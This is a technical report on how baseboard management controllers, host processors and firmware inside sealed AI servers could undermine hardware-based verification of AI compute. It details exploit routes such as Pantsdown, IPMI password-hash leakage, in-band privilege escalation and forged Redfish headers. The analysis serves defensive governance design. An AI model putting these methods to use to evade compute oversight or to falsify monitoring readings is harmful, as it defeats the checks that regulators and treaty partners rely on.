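# Baseboard management controllers, host processors and firmware inside sealed AI servers

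## What a sealed server contains and who might attack it

An AI server is a computer designed around accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Ordinary processors run an operating system and send work to the accelerators. These processors and their operating system are together called the host. A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server's board. Staff use it to remotely start and stop the machine, read its temperatures and repair its software, even when the host is off. Most of these devices run firmware, which is low-level, updatable software that is stored on a device's own memory chip and runs before or beneath the operating system.

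Some proposals for governing AI would seal such a server so that nobody could open it without leaving a trace or setting off a response. The tamper boundary is the physical perimeter of that seal. It protects against physical intrusion but not against data arriving through a network cable, and a useful server needs several cables. The seal's protection therefore depends partly on the BMC, the host and the firmware inside, which an attacker may reach through software without touching the enclosure.

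### Why anyone would want the seal

Demand for verification comes from parties who cannot see into each other's data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two states may forgo a deal they both want because neither can check whether the other is keeping it. The verifier is the treaty partner, regulator or other outside party that needs the check. Chips are better suited to verification than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. But an inspector who walks through a data centre can count machines and trace cables without learning what the machines computed. The code and data would show this, but a company or a military will not reveal them.

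In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing a small processor beside the accelerator to observe its work and sign short claims about it. A claim could state, for instance, that training a model took less than some stated amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. A neutral referee could also inspect everything and report only the verdict, but they doubt that the major powers would ever agree on one. The signature can be trusted only if the machine's owner can neither alter the processor nor copy its signing key, and the enclosure is meant to prevent both.

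An enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a tamper-evident enclosure as one that lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply. Seals and cameras can do this, but they do not prevent the attack, so they help only if someone inspects and the attacker minds getting caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts at once. A typical design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting the mesh changes the reading and triggers the response, and a battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the machine.

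The right response to tampering depends on what the verifier needs. Erasing the keys protects secrets and prevents forged claims, but it does not stop an owner who is willing to lose the keys from continuing to compute. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently. Their options include capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip and microscopic antifuses that make it inoperable. For verification alone, they think tamper evidence is enough, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected.

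Neither kind of enclosure exists yet for a large AI server. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale held the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Accelerators are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

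### The flexHEG design

The proposal in these two works is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, and it serves as a running example. It has two components. The guarantee processor monitors use of the accelerator and checks it against a set of rules. The secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical interference.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for robust guarantees, the guarantee processor has direct access to an "interlock", a component on the accelerator's data path. All data and instructions enter the accelerator through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can monitor them and block them if the rules require it. The interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The guarantee processor handles the exchange of keys between machines, so it can identify which accelerators are working together. Petrie and Aarne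 suggest that the network card is a promising place for these functions. It already sits between the machine and the rest of the cluster, and a third party could replace it.

The rules have to be changeable, since nobody knows what a treaty in five years will require. The guarantee processor would therefore accept new firmware, but only if enough members of a pre-agreed group of parties have signed it. Petrie and colleagues add that the destructive tamper response should be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise an enemy could exploit a software flaw to destroy a whole fleet of accelerators.

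The enclosure could hold any of the following:

- a single chip
- a single accelerator board
- several accelerators in one server tray
- many accelerators in a rack
- something larger still, with an entire data centre as the extreme case

Larger enclosures are probably faster to design but more awkward to maintain. The size also determines which other components end up inside. An enclosure around a tray or a whole server contains the BMC and the host. If the enclosure surrounds only a single chip, they stay outside and the design can treat them as hostile.

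Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates flexHEG as still requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That rating is slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, though this is much less than an interlock inside a sealed enclosure.

### What is in the box

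NVIDIA's DGX B200 is the kind of server that such a scheme might seal. It holds eight B200 GPUs in a chassis about 90 centimetres deep. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists the server's updatable parts, and an earlier release note, *Version 25.02.6*, adds the high-speed network cards. The table combines these parts with the server's published network connections.

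| Part | Job | Firmware | Own connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | The AI computation | GPU start-up firmware | None |
| NVLink switches | Traffic between the GPUs | Yes | None |
| GPU-tray controller | Management of the GPU tray | Its own, plus a programmable chip and a root of trust | None |
| Host processors | Operating system; sending work to the GPUs | Boot firmware, with a root of trust | Through the network cards |
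| BMC | Remote management | Its own, with a root of trust | Its own network socket |
| ConnectX-7 cards | Traffic with other servers | Yes | Compute network |
| BlueField-3 cards | Storage and management traffic | Yes | Storage and management networks |
| Ethernet adapters | Ordinary networking | Yes | Ethernet |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Routing and boosting signals inside the machine | Yes | None |
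| Six power supplies | Electricity | Several images each | Power lines |
| Programmable logic on motherboard and midplane | Low-level board control | Yes | None |
| Drives | Storage | Yes | None |
| TPM | Holding keys and start-up measurements | Yes | None |

A root of trust is a small component that checks or measures whatever starts after it, so everyone has to trust it by assumption. The host's boot firmware follows UEFI, the standard for how host processors start and load an operating system. The TPM, or trusted platform module, is a small security chip.

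The firmware comes from many companies. NVIDIA's guide lists parts from eight others, including Intel, Broadcom, Samsung and the power-supply maker Delta, though some are alternatives that no single machine would contain together. The firmware also changes often enough to matter. The 26.07.1 release, for example, fixed a memory leak in the BMC and included security updates for the GPU tray. Updating the motherboard side one part at a time takes about 85 minutes. A sealed server would still need a way to receive such updates, or it would keep every flaw that researchers found after it was sealed.

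The network connections are the most obvious ways in and out of the server. In a reference installation, NVIDIA uses eight ports for the InfiniBand network that joins servers into a cluster, and the BlueField-3 cards for storage and management. The BMC connects to an out-of-band network, which operators use to manage machines independently of the host and its operating system.

The last column of the table understates how reachable the other parts are. Administrators send commands to a BMC through standard interfaces, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, they can use Redfish over the BMC's network interface to update the machine's firmware. A component with no socket of its own may therefore still receive new code from outside, through the BMC and the server's internal wiring. In the other direction, an administrator logged in to the host can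 reset the BMC. The power cable also carries some information. Harack and colleagues cite work in which someone can extract data from a GPU by sampling its power draw a thousand times a second.

A seal would enclose different components in other machines. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs. According to Petrie and Aarne, each of its compute trays holds two boards, each with two GPUs, a host processor and two network cards. The fast NVLink connections stay inside a DGX B200, but in the GB200 they leave the tray and run to switches elsewhere in the rack. The busiest links in the system would therefore cross a seal around one tray. A seal around the whole rack would enclose them, along with the switch trays, which have their own BMC and boot firmware according to NVIDIA's list of rack software. In the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA has moved the BMC onto a replaceable module and wired the network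 cards directly to the GPUs, so only one device separates an outside network from a GPU.

### Enclosing a part and trusting it

The tamper boundary encloses a volume of hardware. The trusted computing base is the set of components whose correct behaviour the guarantee depends on, and it can be much smaller than what the boundary encloses. Being inside the seal does not by itself make a component safe for the guarantee to rely on.

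In their interlock design, Petrie and Aarne treat the accelerator as a black box. If everything entering and leaving it passes through the interlock, the guarantee processor can check data flows without relying on the accelerator's reports about itself. Harack and colleagues make the same point about enclosures in general, which can support verifiable claims even when an untrusted processor does most of the computation. In such a design, the guarantee would still hold even if the host ran an attacker's code continuously.

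A different design for the same server can require trusting far more components. Confidential computing is a set of processor features that encrypt and isolate a workload so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter it. In the early NVIDIA version that Petrie and Aarne describe, a protected environment on the host processor manages this isolation, so any guarantee based on that version depends on the host processor's security features as well as the GPU's. A design can also depend on a component unintentionally. If a guarantee processor takes its power readings from the BMC, whoever controls the BMC can send it false ones, so the BMC has to be trusted even if the designers did not list it as a trusted component.

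The attack surface is therefore the set of interfaces through which an attacker can send input to the trusted part or take output from it. A drive with buggy firmware adds little to it if the trusted part never relies on the drive and the drive cannot interfere. The second condition is harder to establish than the first. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any hardware physically near the computing or networking equipment could be used in an attack, and every component inside a server is near that equipment.

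### Intruders, tenants and owners

Server security is usually designed to stop outsiders who have no legitimate access and want to steal something. At an AI company, the target is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Petrie and Aarne point out that compromising a single device might be enough to take them. The intruder starts with whatever the networks expose, so strong passwords, prompt updates and a separate management network all help a good deal.

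A malicious tenant rents a server from a cloud company and is allowed to run code on the host and accelerators, but normally has no BMC account or physical access to the machine. The tenant's code might escape the space the cloud company allotted to it, perhaps into another customer's work or into firmware, where it could remain after the lease ends. Amazon's Nitro system, one of the models for flexHEG's network-card design, guards against tenants by moving security-sensitive jobs off the host and onto a separate card.

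Governance makes the server's owner a possible attacker too. O'Gara and colleagues observe that hardware security has mostly protected users' secrets, whereas in compliance monitoring the users themselves may be the attackers. An owner is in a far stronger position than an intruder. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes large installations in which the customer owns and manages the hardware. Such a customer holds the administrator passwords, has root access to the host (unrestricted control of its operating system) and runs the management network.

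Much standard security advice fails when the attacker is the server's owner. A login screen doesn't keep the owner out, because the owner is an authorised administrator. Putting the BMC on an isolated network blocks strangers but leaves the owner connected. Updates don't solve the problem either, because, as Petrie and Aarne note, operators could decline to install them. An owner looking for a way in might prefer an old version with a known vulnerability.

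Checks that administrator rights do not override can constrain a server's owner. Secure boot runs only start-up code that carries an accepted signature, which helps if someone other than the owner holds the signing key. Rollback protection, enforced in hardware, refuses firmware older than a stored version number. Attestation produces a signed report of the firmware or software a device has loaded, which a verifier can check from outside. All three are only as good as the components inside the server that they depend on.

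### Covert and overt adversaries

Owners also differ in how much they mind being caught. The threat-model appendix in Petrie and Aarne's report distinguishes covert adversaries, who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who have decided to break the rules openly.

The milder covert threat is a company evading domestic regulation. To limit the risk of whistleblowers, it would involve few staff and tamper with few machines, perhaps reporting them lost before an inspection. The appendix's precedent is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars cheat emissions tests. A state secretly evading a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the problem, and might have helped design the verification hardware, which would have given it a chance to plant subtle weaknesses. An overt adversary is a state that has abandoned its commitments. It could assign thousands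 of experts to find a flaw, then exploit it across its entire stock of accelerators.

Against physical attacks, a tamper-evident enclosure deters an adversary who fears exposure, but only a tamper-responding one stops an adversary who does not. Ansari argues on similar grounds that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. Even a nation-state would find it uneconomic to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time.

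That reasoning holds for drills and ion beams but applies poorly to software. Exploiting firmware comes first in the appendix's list of attacks, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for firmware flaws, or buy information about them, partly because such flaws "offer plausible deniability if detected". A covert owner who gets in through the BMC leaves the seal intact, so inspecting it won't reveal the attack. Software attacks are also easier to repeat, because a flaw in one server's firmware is usually present in every server running the same version. This matters most for evading limits on use, which may require compromising thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas stealing weights requires compromising only one. Ansari attributes such attacks mainly to commercial evaders and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle deal with them. If those defences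 fail, a tamper-responsive enclosure won't stop an overt owner either, because the attack doesn't cut the mesh and so doesn't trigger a response.

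## How the management controller is connected to the rest of the server

Any software attack on a sealed server must use a connection that the seal leaves working, and the BMC has unusually many. It receives commands from a management network and from the host, it can control the host, and it exchanges messages with power supplies, network cards and GPUs. An attacker's gains depend on where they start and on which of these links the manufacturer or owner has closed.

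### A computer that starts first and stops last

A BMC has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts. *Empirical Study on BMC Firmware Vulnerabilities* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2026) describes typical BMC software as a small Linux system with two main parts. A message handler receives and interprets commands, and a management subsystem carries them out, for example by reading a sensor, switching the power or installing firmware. The security researcher HD Moore, who collected and took apart BMC firmware from 40 vendors, reports in *Lights Out* (2026) that HPE's iLO4, an older BMC that many companies still run, instead uses a commercial real-time operating system.

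BMCs are modest computers by server standards. The BMC of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform has two gigabytes of memory and two 64-megabyte flash chips, according to *Add NVIDIA VR144NVL board* (Shannon, 2025), a hardware description written for the Linux kernel. One chip holds the start-up program, the kernel and a read-only file system, and the other holds settings and up to 40 megabytes of logs.

The BMC runs on an auxiliary power supply that is live whenever the server is plugged in. The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how to restart a whole rack. Staff restore mains power, wait two minutes for the BMCs, check that they respond on the network, and only then use them to switch on the machines that do the computing. The BMC also keeps running when the host shuts down. Nothing installed on the host can therefore observe the BMC starting up, and reinstalling the host's operating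 system or replacing its disks leaves the BMC's flash untouched.

### What IPMI and Redfish let an administrator do

IPMI, the older interface, sorts commands by the privilege they require. An Operator can typically switch the host on and off and choose what it boots from, while an Administrator can also manage accounts and install firmware. Surprisingly, in 19 of the 22 product entries Moore compared, the firmware registered the host's text console at a privilege level below an ordinary user's, although a device may enforce a stricter rule than the one it registers.

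Manufacturers also add their own commands. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries from 19 vendors for commands that reach the host in some way. Many do routine things, such as pressing the power button or reading an error log, but 252 reach what Moore calls arbitrary host silicon and firmware, which includes processor registers, main memory and the flash chip that holds the host's boot firmware.

Redfish works more like a modern web service, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the more secure of the two because it assigns rights by role. It is no less powerful. On a GB200 compute tray, according to NVIDIA, an administrator can use Redfish to do all of the following:

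- shut the host down, cut its power or simulate pulling out the power cord
- upload firmware for the tray and read the installed versions
- turn hardware write protection on or off
- create accounts and change passwords
- reset the host's boot settings to their defaults
- clear the event logs and erase the BMC's own storage
- disable IPMI, which NVIDIA recommends where nobody needs it

An owner can clear the logs with an ordinary command, so a verifier can't rely on them much unless copies also go somewhere the owner doesn't control.

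### From the network to the BMC

Data centre network diagrams usually show the BMC with its own socket, connected to a switch port with access rules for management traffic. GB200 trays follow this pattern, with one management socket for the BMC and two more for the separate BMCs on the tray's BlueField-3 network cards. NVIDIA connects all three to the out-of-band network.

On other servers the BMC shares a network port with the host. A link called NC-SI joins the BMC to the host's network card, which picks out the BMC's traffic by its network address. Moore points out that the BMC is then subject to access rules written for the server. The board designer decides which wiring is available, often long before anyone plans the network. Where a board supports both, an IPMI command can change the mode. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require Administrator rights for that command, while Huawei requires only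 Operator rights.

An attacker needs a valid account or a flaw in the login software to use either kind of port, and BMCs have had many such flaws. The attacker can then do whatever the account allows. Operators can restrict access by disabling IPMI, filtering the addresses that may connect, or leaving the cable unplugged.

Leaving a sealed server's management socket empty means no management cable crosses the tamper boundary, but this is weak protection on a board with shared wiring. Anyone able to send a command that changes the port mode could move the BMC onto the cable that carries the host's ordinary traffic, and the next link gives the host's administrator a way to send that kind of command.

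### From the host to the BMC

Software on the host can communicate with the BMC over an internal channel, which engineers call in-band because it runs through the host. Administrators use it to read sensors or install BMC firmware without using the network. On many servers, this channel is usually KCS, a simple message interface that carries IPMI commands and requires no login.

OpenBMC, the open-source BMC software, treats every command on this channel as coming from an Administrator, because there is no login session and therefore no user whose rights it could check. Moore reports that someone with root access to the host can therefore rename a BMC user, set a new password and raise the account's privileges, without knowing any existing BMC password. They could then log in over the network with that account. HPE's iLO similarly logs in host software automatically, based on where the request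 comes from. On an iLO4, Moore also used commands from the host to read the factory-set administrator password.

Owners can close this channel. OpenBMC includes a filter that passes only approved commands, but the manufacturer has to enable it, and Lenovo lets administrators set the privilege level. Moore recommends disabling the channel, as cloud companies that rent out whole machines already do. Moore lists NVIDIA among the companies that build on OpenBMC, but does not report whether NVIDIA's versions enable the filter. NVIDIA's *Switch BMC User Manual* describes a link of this general kind in the switch trays of a GB200 rack, where an internal Ethernet-over-USB connection joins the tray's operating system to its BMC.

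An open in-band channel gives a tenant with root access a way out of the rented machine and into the cloud company's management system. An ordinary owner gains little from it because they already have the BMC password. That could change under a governance scheme in which the verifier sealed the server and kept the BMC passwords, so that the owner could use the host but not reconfigure the machine. If the in-band channel were open, the owner could set a new password from the host and defeat this arrangement without exploiting a software flaw.

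### Pantsdown

The in-band channel gives the host an administrator's rights over the BMC. In January 2019, Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues disclosed *CVE-2019-6260*, a flaw that gave the host even more control and that they nicknamed Pantsdown. In two widely used BMC chips, the AST2400 and AST2500 from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, the host could read and write the BMC's memory directly, bypassing its operating system and accounts.

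The cause was a set of bridges that ASPEED deliberately built between outside connections and the BMC chip's internal bus. The chip's processor uses this bus to reach memory, flash storage and device controls at numbered addresses. The bridges were meant to let engineers recover a BMC during development, or let a host operate the BMC's hardware if the BMC had no firmware. Several of them were open whenever the chip powered up and stayed open unless firmware closed them.

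| Route into the BMC | At power-up | What it exposes | Closing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge on the low-speed board bus | Open | Reading and writing at any BMC address | One setting blocks writing only; blocking reads also disables some of the host's other functions |
| Bridge through the BMC's graphics device | Open | Reading and writing at any BMC address | Firmware can disable it or restrict writing |
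| Memory-copying engine | Open | All of the BMC's memory, if misconfigured | Start-up software can confine it to video memory |
| Debug serial port | Open, behind a fixed password | The BMC's addresses | Firmware can disable it |
| Second bridge on the low-speed bus | Closed | Parts of the BMC's addresses | Leave it disabled |
| Second bridge on PCIe, the fast bus for cards | Closed | Limited parts of the BMC's addresses | Leave it disabled |

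An attacker needs root access to the host to use the bridges on the two buses. The debug port requires a cable to a physical socket, and it is reachable from a network only if the owner has connected that socket to a device that shares serial ports remotely. With full access, an attacker can copy or replace the BMC's firmware, change the passwords held in its memory, or stop its processor until someone disconnects the power. Jeffery and colleagues found the problem under OpenBMC and under BMC software from AMI and Supermicro, on machines with two families of host processor.

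Jeffery and colleagues warn that a certain kind of BMC restart returns the chip to its power-up state, which reopens closed bridges until the firmware has run again. The host can usually trigger a BMC restart, but they think few systems use this kind.

Manufacturers can make the repair by changing settings, but some took years to do so. SecurityWeek reported that Supermicro, IBM, HP and Gigabyte published advisories around the time of the disclosure. In 2021 the security company Eclypsium obtained a QuantaGrid D52B, a server from Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT), and installed the newest firmware on QCT's website, which dated from April 2019. Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* reports that the company's researchers could still go from root access on the host to running their own code on the BMC. They told QCT in October 2021. QCT (2022) announced on 30 May 2022 that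 it had closed the interfaces by changing settings in the ASPEED chip, as ASPEED had advised, and that customers could get the new firmware on request.

The internet company Cloudflare ran the same model. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, report that some of its firmware versions were vulnerable and others were not, that the company patched the affected machines, and that its logs showed no malicious activity. Cloudflare also limits which applications on a host may contact the BMC. This limit is a sensible precaution against an intruder who has taken over a single application, but an owner with root access to the host could remove it.

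Pantsdown is more useful to an owner than the in-band channel because access to the BMC's memory lets the owner change its software, including any part that a verifier might want to rely on. Administrator rights only let the owner use that software as it is. The fix for Pantsdown is applied by firmware, so an owner could keep the bridges open by refusing the update or restoring an old version.

Current NVIDIA racks use a newer chip, the AST2600. NVIDIA's engineers name it as the BMC for the GB200 in Thai (2025), *Add device tree for Nvidia's GB200NVL BMC*, and for Vera Rubin in Huang (2026), *Add NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC*. The 2019 Pantsdown disclosure covers only the two older chips, and its finders had not investigated others. Seven years later, Moore listed only the same two as leaving the factory with open bridges. The AST2600 also supports secure boot for the BMC's own firmware, which Eclypsium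 welcomes but does not consider a complete fix. Pantsdown therefore does not prove that the GB200 has a hole. It is better evidence about manufacturers, some of whom left a documented recovery feature open for more than three years after a public warning.

### From the BMC to the host

Most of the BMC's influence over the host comes from features that customers pay for. A remote administrator can see the host's screen, type on its keyboard, attach a disk image that the host treats as a USB drive, and boot the host from that image. Dell's BMC also supplies virtual disks containing maintenance programs, which the host's processor runs before any operating system has loaded. An attacker who controlled the BMC could supply different programs.

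NVIDIA's offensive security team studied BMC firmware made by AMI, which many server companies use, and described the results in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. After taking over the BMC, the team used its ordinary remote screen and keyboard to change the host's start-up options and get a command line without a host password. Secure boot was off on that machine. If it had been on, the team could have turned it off the same way, unless the owner had set a password on the boot settings. The team also found an interface through which the BMC could write directly to the flash chip holding the host's boot firmware, and confirmed that they could disable secure boot by editing the settings stored there.

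Someone needs a BMC account with sufficient privileges, or control of the BMC itself, to use the console, boot media and power controls. Owners can disable some of these features, but a server without remote power control or a console is hard to run, especially if nobody is allowed to open it.

The BMC is also connected to the host's processor through slow side channels, separate from the processor's main buses, which it can use to read temperatures and adjust power limits. On Intel processors, some manufacturers' commands can use this channel, called PECI, to reach the processor's configuration and internal registers. On AMD machines, Moore found a group of commands with seven kinds of write, which affect power limits, processor speed, temperature control and memory throttling. Six vendors registered these commands at the privilege level of an ordinary user, and the BMC passed the values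 to the processor without filtering them. A more general command, present in the firmware of 17 of the 19 vendors, gives access to the small control buses that connect the board's memory modules, power supplies and power-management chips. It may therefore also give access to the voltages they supply.

The BMC needs some of these links for cooling and power management, so switching them all off isn't realistic. Removing or restricting the commands that expose these links to remote users would be more practical. Moore's findings do not apply directly to a GB200 tray, whose host processors are NVIDIA's Grace chips rather than Intel's or AMD's.

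An HPE iLO4 can also map a 16-megabyte window of the host's memory into its own address space. Code running on the BMC can then read and write that memory without logging in to the host or installing a program there, and the host's operating system cannot detect this access. Moore describes two demonstrations from 2019. In one, Czarny, Gazet and Guinet used an iLO4 to recover the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from the memory of a host that the malware had locked. In the other, Nicolas Iooss showed that Dell's iDRAC could also read host memory.

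Both demonstrations required control of the BMC's software, which an administrator's login does not normally provide. Modern processors contain an input-output memory management unit, or IOMMU, which limits the memory addresses that each attached device can reach. Moore notes that suitable IOMMU settings can block a BMC's attempts to reach the host's memory. However, if the host runs virtual machines and its settings let a device reach a virtual machine's memory, the BMC may be able to reach that memory too.

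The iLO4 already has the role on the host's PCIe bus that this attack needs, so other machines are harder to attack this way. On Supermicro servers with ASPEED chips, an attacker must first clear the chip's protections, give the BMC that role and restart the host. Moore found this even harder on a recent Supermicro model with an AST2600. Based on attempts on several makes of server, Moore judges that chains of flaws often give an attacker full control of the BMC's operating system, but that altering its firmware is hard and reaching the host from the BMC is harder.

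An owner with root access to the host can already read most of its memory, so access through the BMC adds little. It would matter more if a guarantee relied on keeping something in the host's memory hidden from the owner. Control over how the host starts looks more generally useful to such an attacker, since it takes effect before the host's own software can check anything.

### From other components to the BMC

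The BMC also receives data from the components it manages. Network cards, power supplies, GPUs and the boards that hold drives can connect to an internal management bus, on which devices exchange messages using a standard called MCTP. The BMC queries each device, and the reply identifies the device, lists its sensors and gives the length of the data to come.

According to Moore, the only check on a device on this path is whether it is attached to the bus. The BMC software that Moore examined did not authenticate the devices, and some of it used the lengths they supplied without checking them, so a malicious reply could overflow the BMC's memory. One such error occurred while the BMC was processing a firmware update, before it had checked the update's signature.

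An attacker needs a misbehaving component to use this route. Moore's examples are a counterfeit part, a second-hand adapter board, and a network card with flawed firmware. At most, the attacker could gain control of the BMC and its links to everything else. None of the controls Moore recommends to operators switches off the bus, and a BMC without it would lose many of its readings.

A tamper boundary helps with two of those examples. If a trusted party inspects the parts and then seals the server, nobody can later swap in a counterfeit without breaching the enclosure. The boundary doesn't help with the network card, because someone may be able to change the card's firmware through the cable that connects it to the outside. A sound enclosure would completely close off the debug connectors and exposed flash chips that Lee and colleagues list as physical routes into a BMC, as long as no debug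 cable passed through the wall.

### From the BMC to the accelerators

NVIDIA's larger systems put a second management controller, the HMC, between the BMC and the GPUs. HMC stands for HGX Management Controller in servers with eight GPUs on one board, but the GB200 guide calls it the Host Management Controller. The HMC is in effect another BMC, with its own firmware, event log and administrator. The two controllers manage a GB200 tray jointly, and outside access goes through the BMC.

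Firmware updates for the accelerators take the same path. On a DGX B300, administrators send updates for the GPU tray to the main BMC as one package that covers every component on the tray, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. AMI, which sells BMC software for these systems, lists GPUs, NVLink switches, PCIe switches and signal-boosting chips among the devices it can manage, on machines with or without an HMC. Lenovo says that in its version of the newer GB300 rack, the tray's BMC handles inventory, settings and firmware updates, while administrators monitor the GPUs mainly from the host.

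The BMC can also receive readings from the GPUs. OpenBMC's code history includes a component, written partly by NVIDIA engineers, that queries NVIDIA GPUs over MCTP for their power, energy use, temperature and voltage. The component can then publish these readings through Redfish, so a compromised BMC could falsify them.

The board also has direct control wires, and the signal names in Shannon's description of the Vera Rubin BMC suggest what they are for. Some outputs reset the HMC or put it into recovery mode, and another appears to switch the connection to the HMC's flash chip. Others reset or recover a small controller associated with the GPUs. Other lines choose which device the host processor boots from, force the processor into recovery, and control write protection for the whole board. The names don't prove what an attacker could do with these wires, because the receiving chip may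 still refuse unsigned firmware. But whoever controls the BMC can probably interrupt the HMC and the host at will and choose when they restart.

In March 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, which preceded the B200. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) records that an administrator of the BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC, with possible consequences that included running code on it and tampering with data. NVIDIA classed this as a vulnerability, so it presumably means the two sets of rights to be separate. An owner already has administrator rights on the BMC, so the HMC could contain an owner's attack only if that separation held.

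By the counts in NVIDIA's GB200 guide, a rack has 63 BMCs attached to the management network, not counting the HMCs. Each of the 18 compute trays has one BMC plus two BlueField-3 cards with a BMC each, and each of the nine switch trays has one BMC. A seal around one compute tray would enclose three BMCs and an HMC. A seal around a single GPU would enclose no BMCs, but the GPU would still need a management connection through the seal for the BMC to read its temperature or update its firmware.

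## How management controllers have been broken into

Anyone who reaches a BMC over a network normally has to log in before giving it powerful commands. An outsider needs a flaw in the login or one they can exploit without logging in. An owner who has the password needs a flaw that turns an administrator's ordinary rights into control of the BMC's software. Researchers have found many flaws of both kinds since 2013. Manufacturers cannot fix one of the oldest login flaws because the IPMI standard requires the behaviour that causes it.

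### The IPMI login

Under IPMI 2.0, the caller and the BMC exchange six messages to open a session:

1. The caller asks for a session and proposes cryptographic methods.
2. The BMC replies with a session number.
3. The caller sends a username, the role it wants and a random number.
4. The BMC replies with its own random number and a code computed from that user's password.
5. The caller sends back a code that proves it knows the password.
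6. The BMC confirms this and opens the session.

The code in message 4 lets the caller check that it has reached the right machine, since only a BMC that knows the password could have computed it. The BMC uses an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some data and produces a short fingerprint:

code = HMAC(password; session numbers, random numbers, device identifier, role, username)

Nobody can run this function backwards to recover the password. But every input except the password is public, so anyone who holds the code can guess a password, run the function and see whether the result matches.

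The flaw is that the BMC sends its code before the caller has proved that it knows the password. A stranger can therefore collect the code, abandon the login and test password guesses against the code on another computer. As Moore points out, no session has begun, so the BMC doesn't record a failed login or lock the account. Dan Farmer, a security researcher, published the problem in 2013, and the public catalogue of security flaws lists it as CVE-2013-4786. A manufacturer that left the code out of message 4 would no longer conform to IPMI 2.0. Owners can avoid the flaw only by turning IPMI off or blocking access to it.

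The standard also affects how a BMC stores passwords. Most login systems store only a one-way hash of each password, but a BMC needs the password itself to compute the HMAC. It can encrypt the stored password, but it must also be able to decrypt it. Moore found that OpenBMC derives the decryption key from a file stored beside the passwords. Lenovo keeps a separate key for each board in a secure chip. Supermicro builds a single key into its firmware, so anyone with a copy of that firmware can decrypt a password database exported from any machine running it.

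The harm the leaked code does depends on the password. HPE prints a factory password on a label on each server, and on some older machines it consists of eight digits. That gives 100 million possibilities, which one graphics card can test in seconds. Eight characters drawn from 34 symbols give 1.8 trillion. A random password of 20 letters and digits, the longest IPMI 2.0 allows, has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, far too many to search. Setting such a password makes the leak almost useless, although it doesn't remove it. Many owners keep the factory password instead. Moore recovered the factory passwords of 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations, nearly all of them the old iLO4 model.

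The attacker also needs a valid username, so Moore recommends a different one for every device. Unique usernames may not help if the BMC leaks them too. NVIDIA's offensive security team found that AMI's firmware compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. The response time therefore depended on how much of a guess was right, and the team used it to work out usernames remotely.

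In Moore's 2026 internet scan, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI, and 24,129 of them (59%) gave a password-derived code to an unauthenticated caller. Other totals in the same slides give 23,288 out of 50,945, or 46%. Neither share reaches 100%, presumably because the scanner had to guess usernames. In Moore's sample of devices on internal company networks, the share was 85%.

Another group, Lava, scanned the internet in May 2026 and got similar results. BTW Media reports that 66.9% of the 36,872 addresses Lava found returned such a code. Lava also recovered the factory-format passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider. Its researchers did not log in, and they say the provider later fixed the exposure. Two machines are a tiny sample, but they show that companies running AI hardware can make this mistake too.

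Two other IPMI flaws from 2013 are easier to deal with because owners can turn off the settings that cause them. One setting disables authentication, and 697 internet hosts still opened a session without a password. The other allows logins with an empty username, which 7,614 hosts accepted.

### Requests that falsely claim to come from the host

A BMC that trusts software on the host has to work out whether a request came from the host. AMI's BMC software, MegaRAC, relied partly on the request's headers, which are lines of text that the sender writes and includes with every web request.

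Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CVE-2024-54085, a flaw the company disclosed in March 2025. An attacker who could reach the BMC's Redfish interface over a network could send a request with a false header that made it appear to come from the host. The BMC then granted full administrator access without a password. From there, the attacker could install malicious firmware, keep the server restarting indefinitely or set voltages high enough to damage the hardware permanently. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

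Eclypsium had already reported a login bypass using forged headers in the same software in 2023. AMI's earlier fix evidently left at least one place where the software trusted a header.

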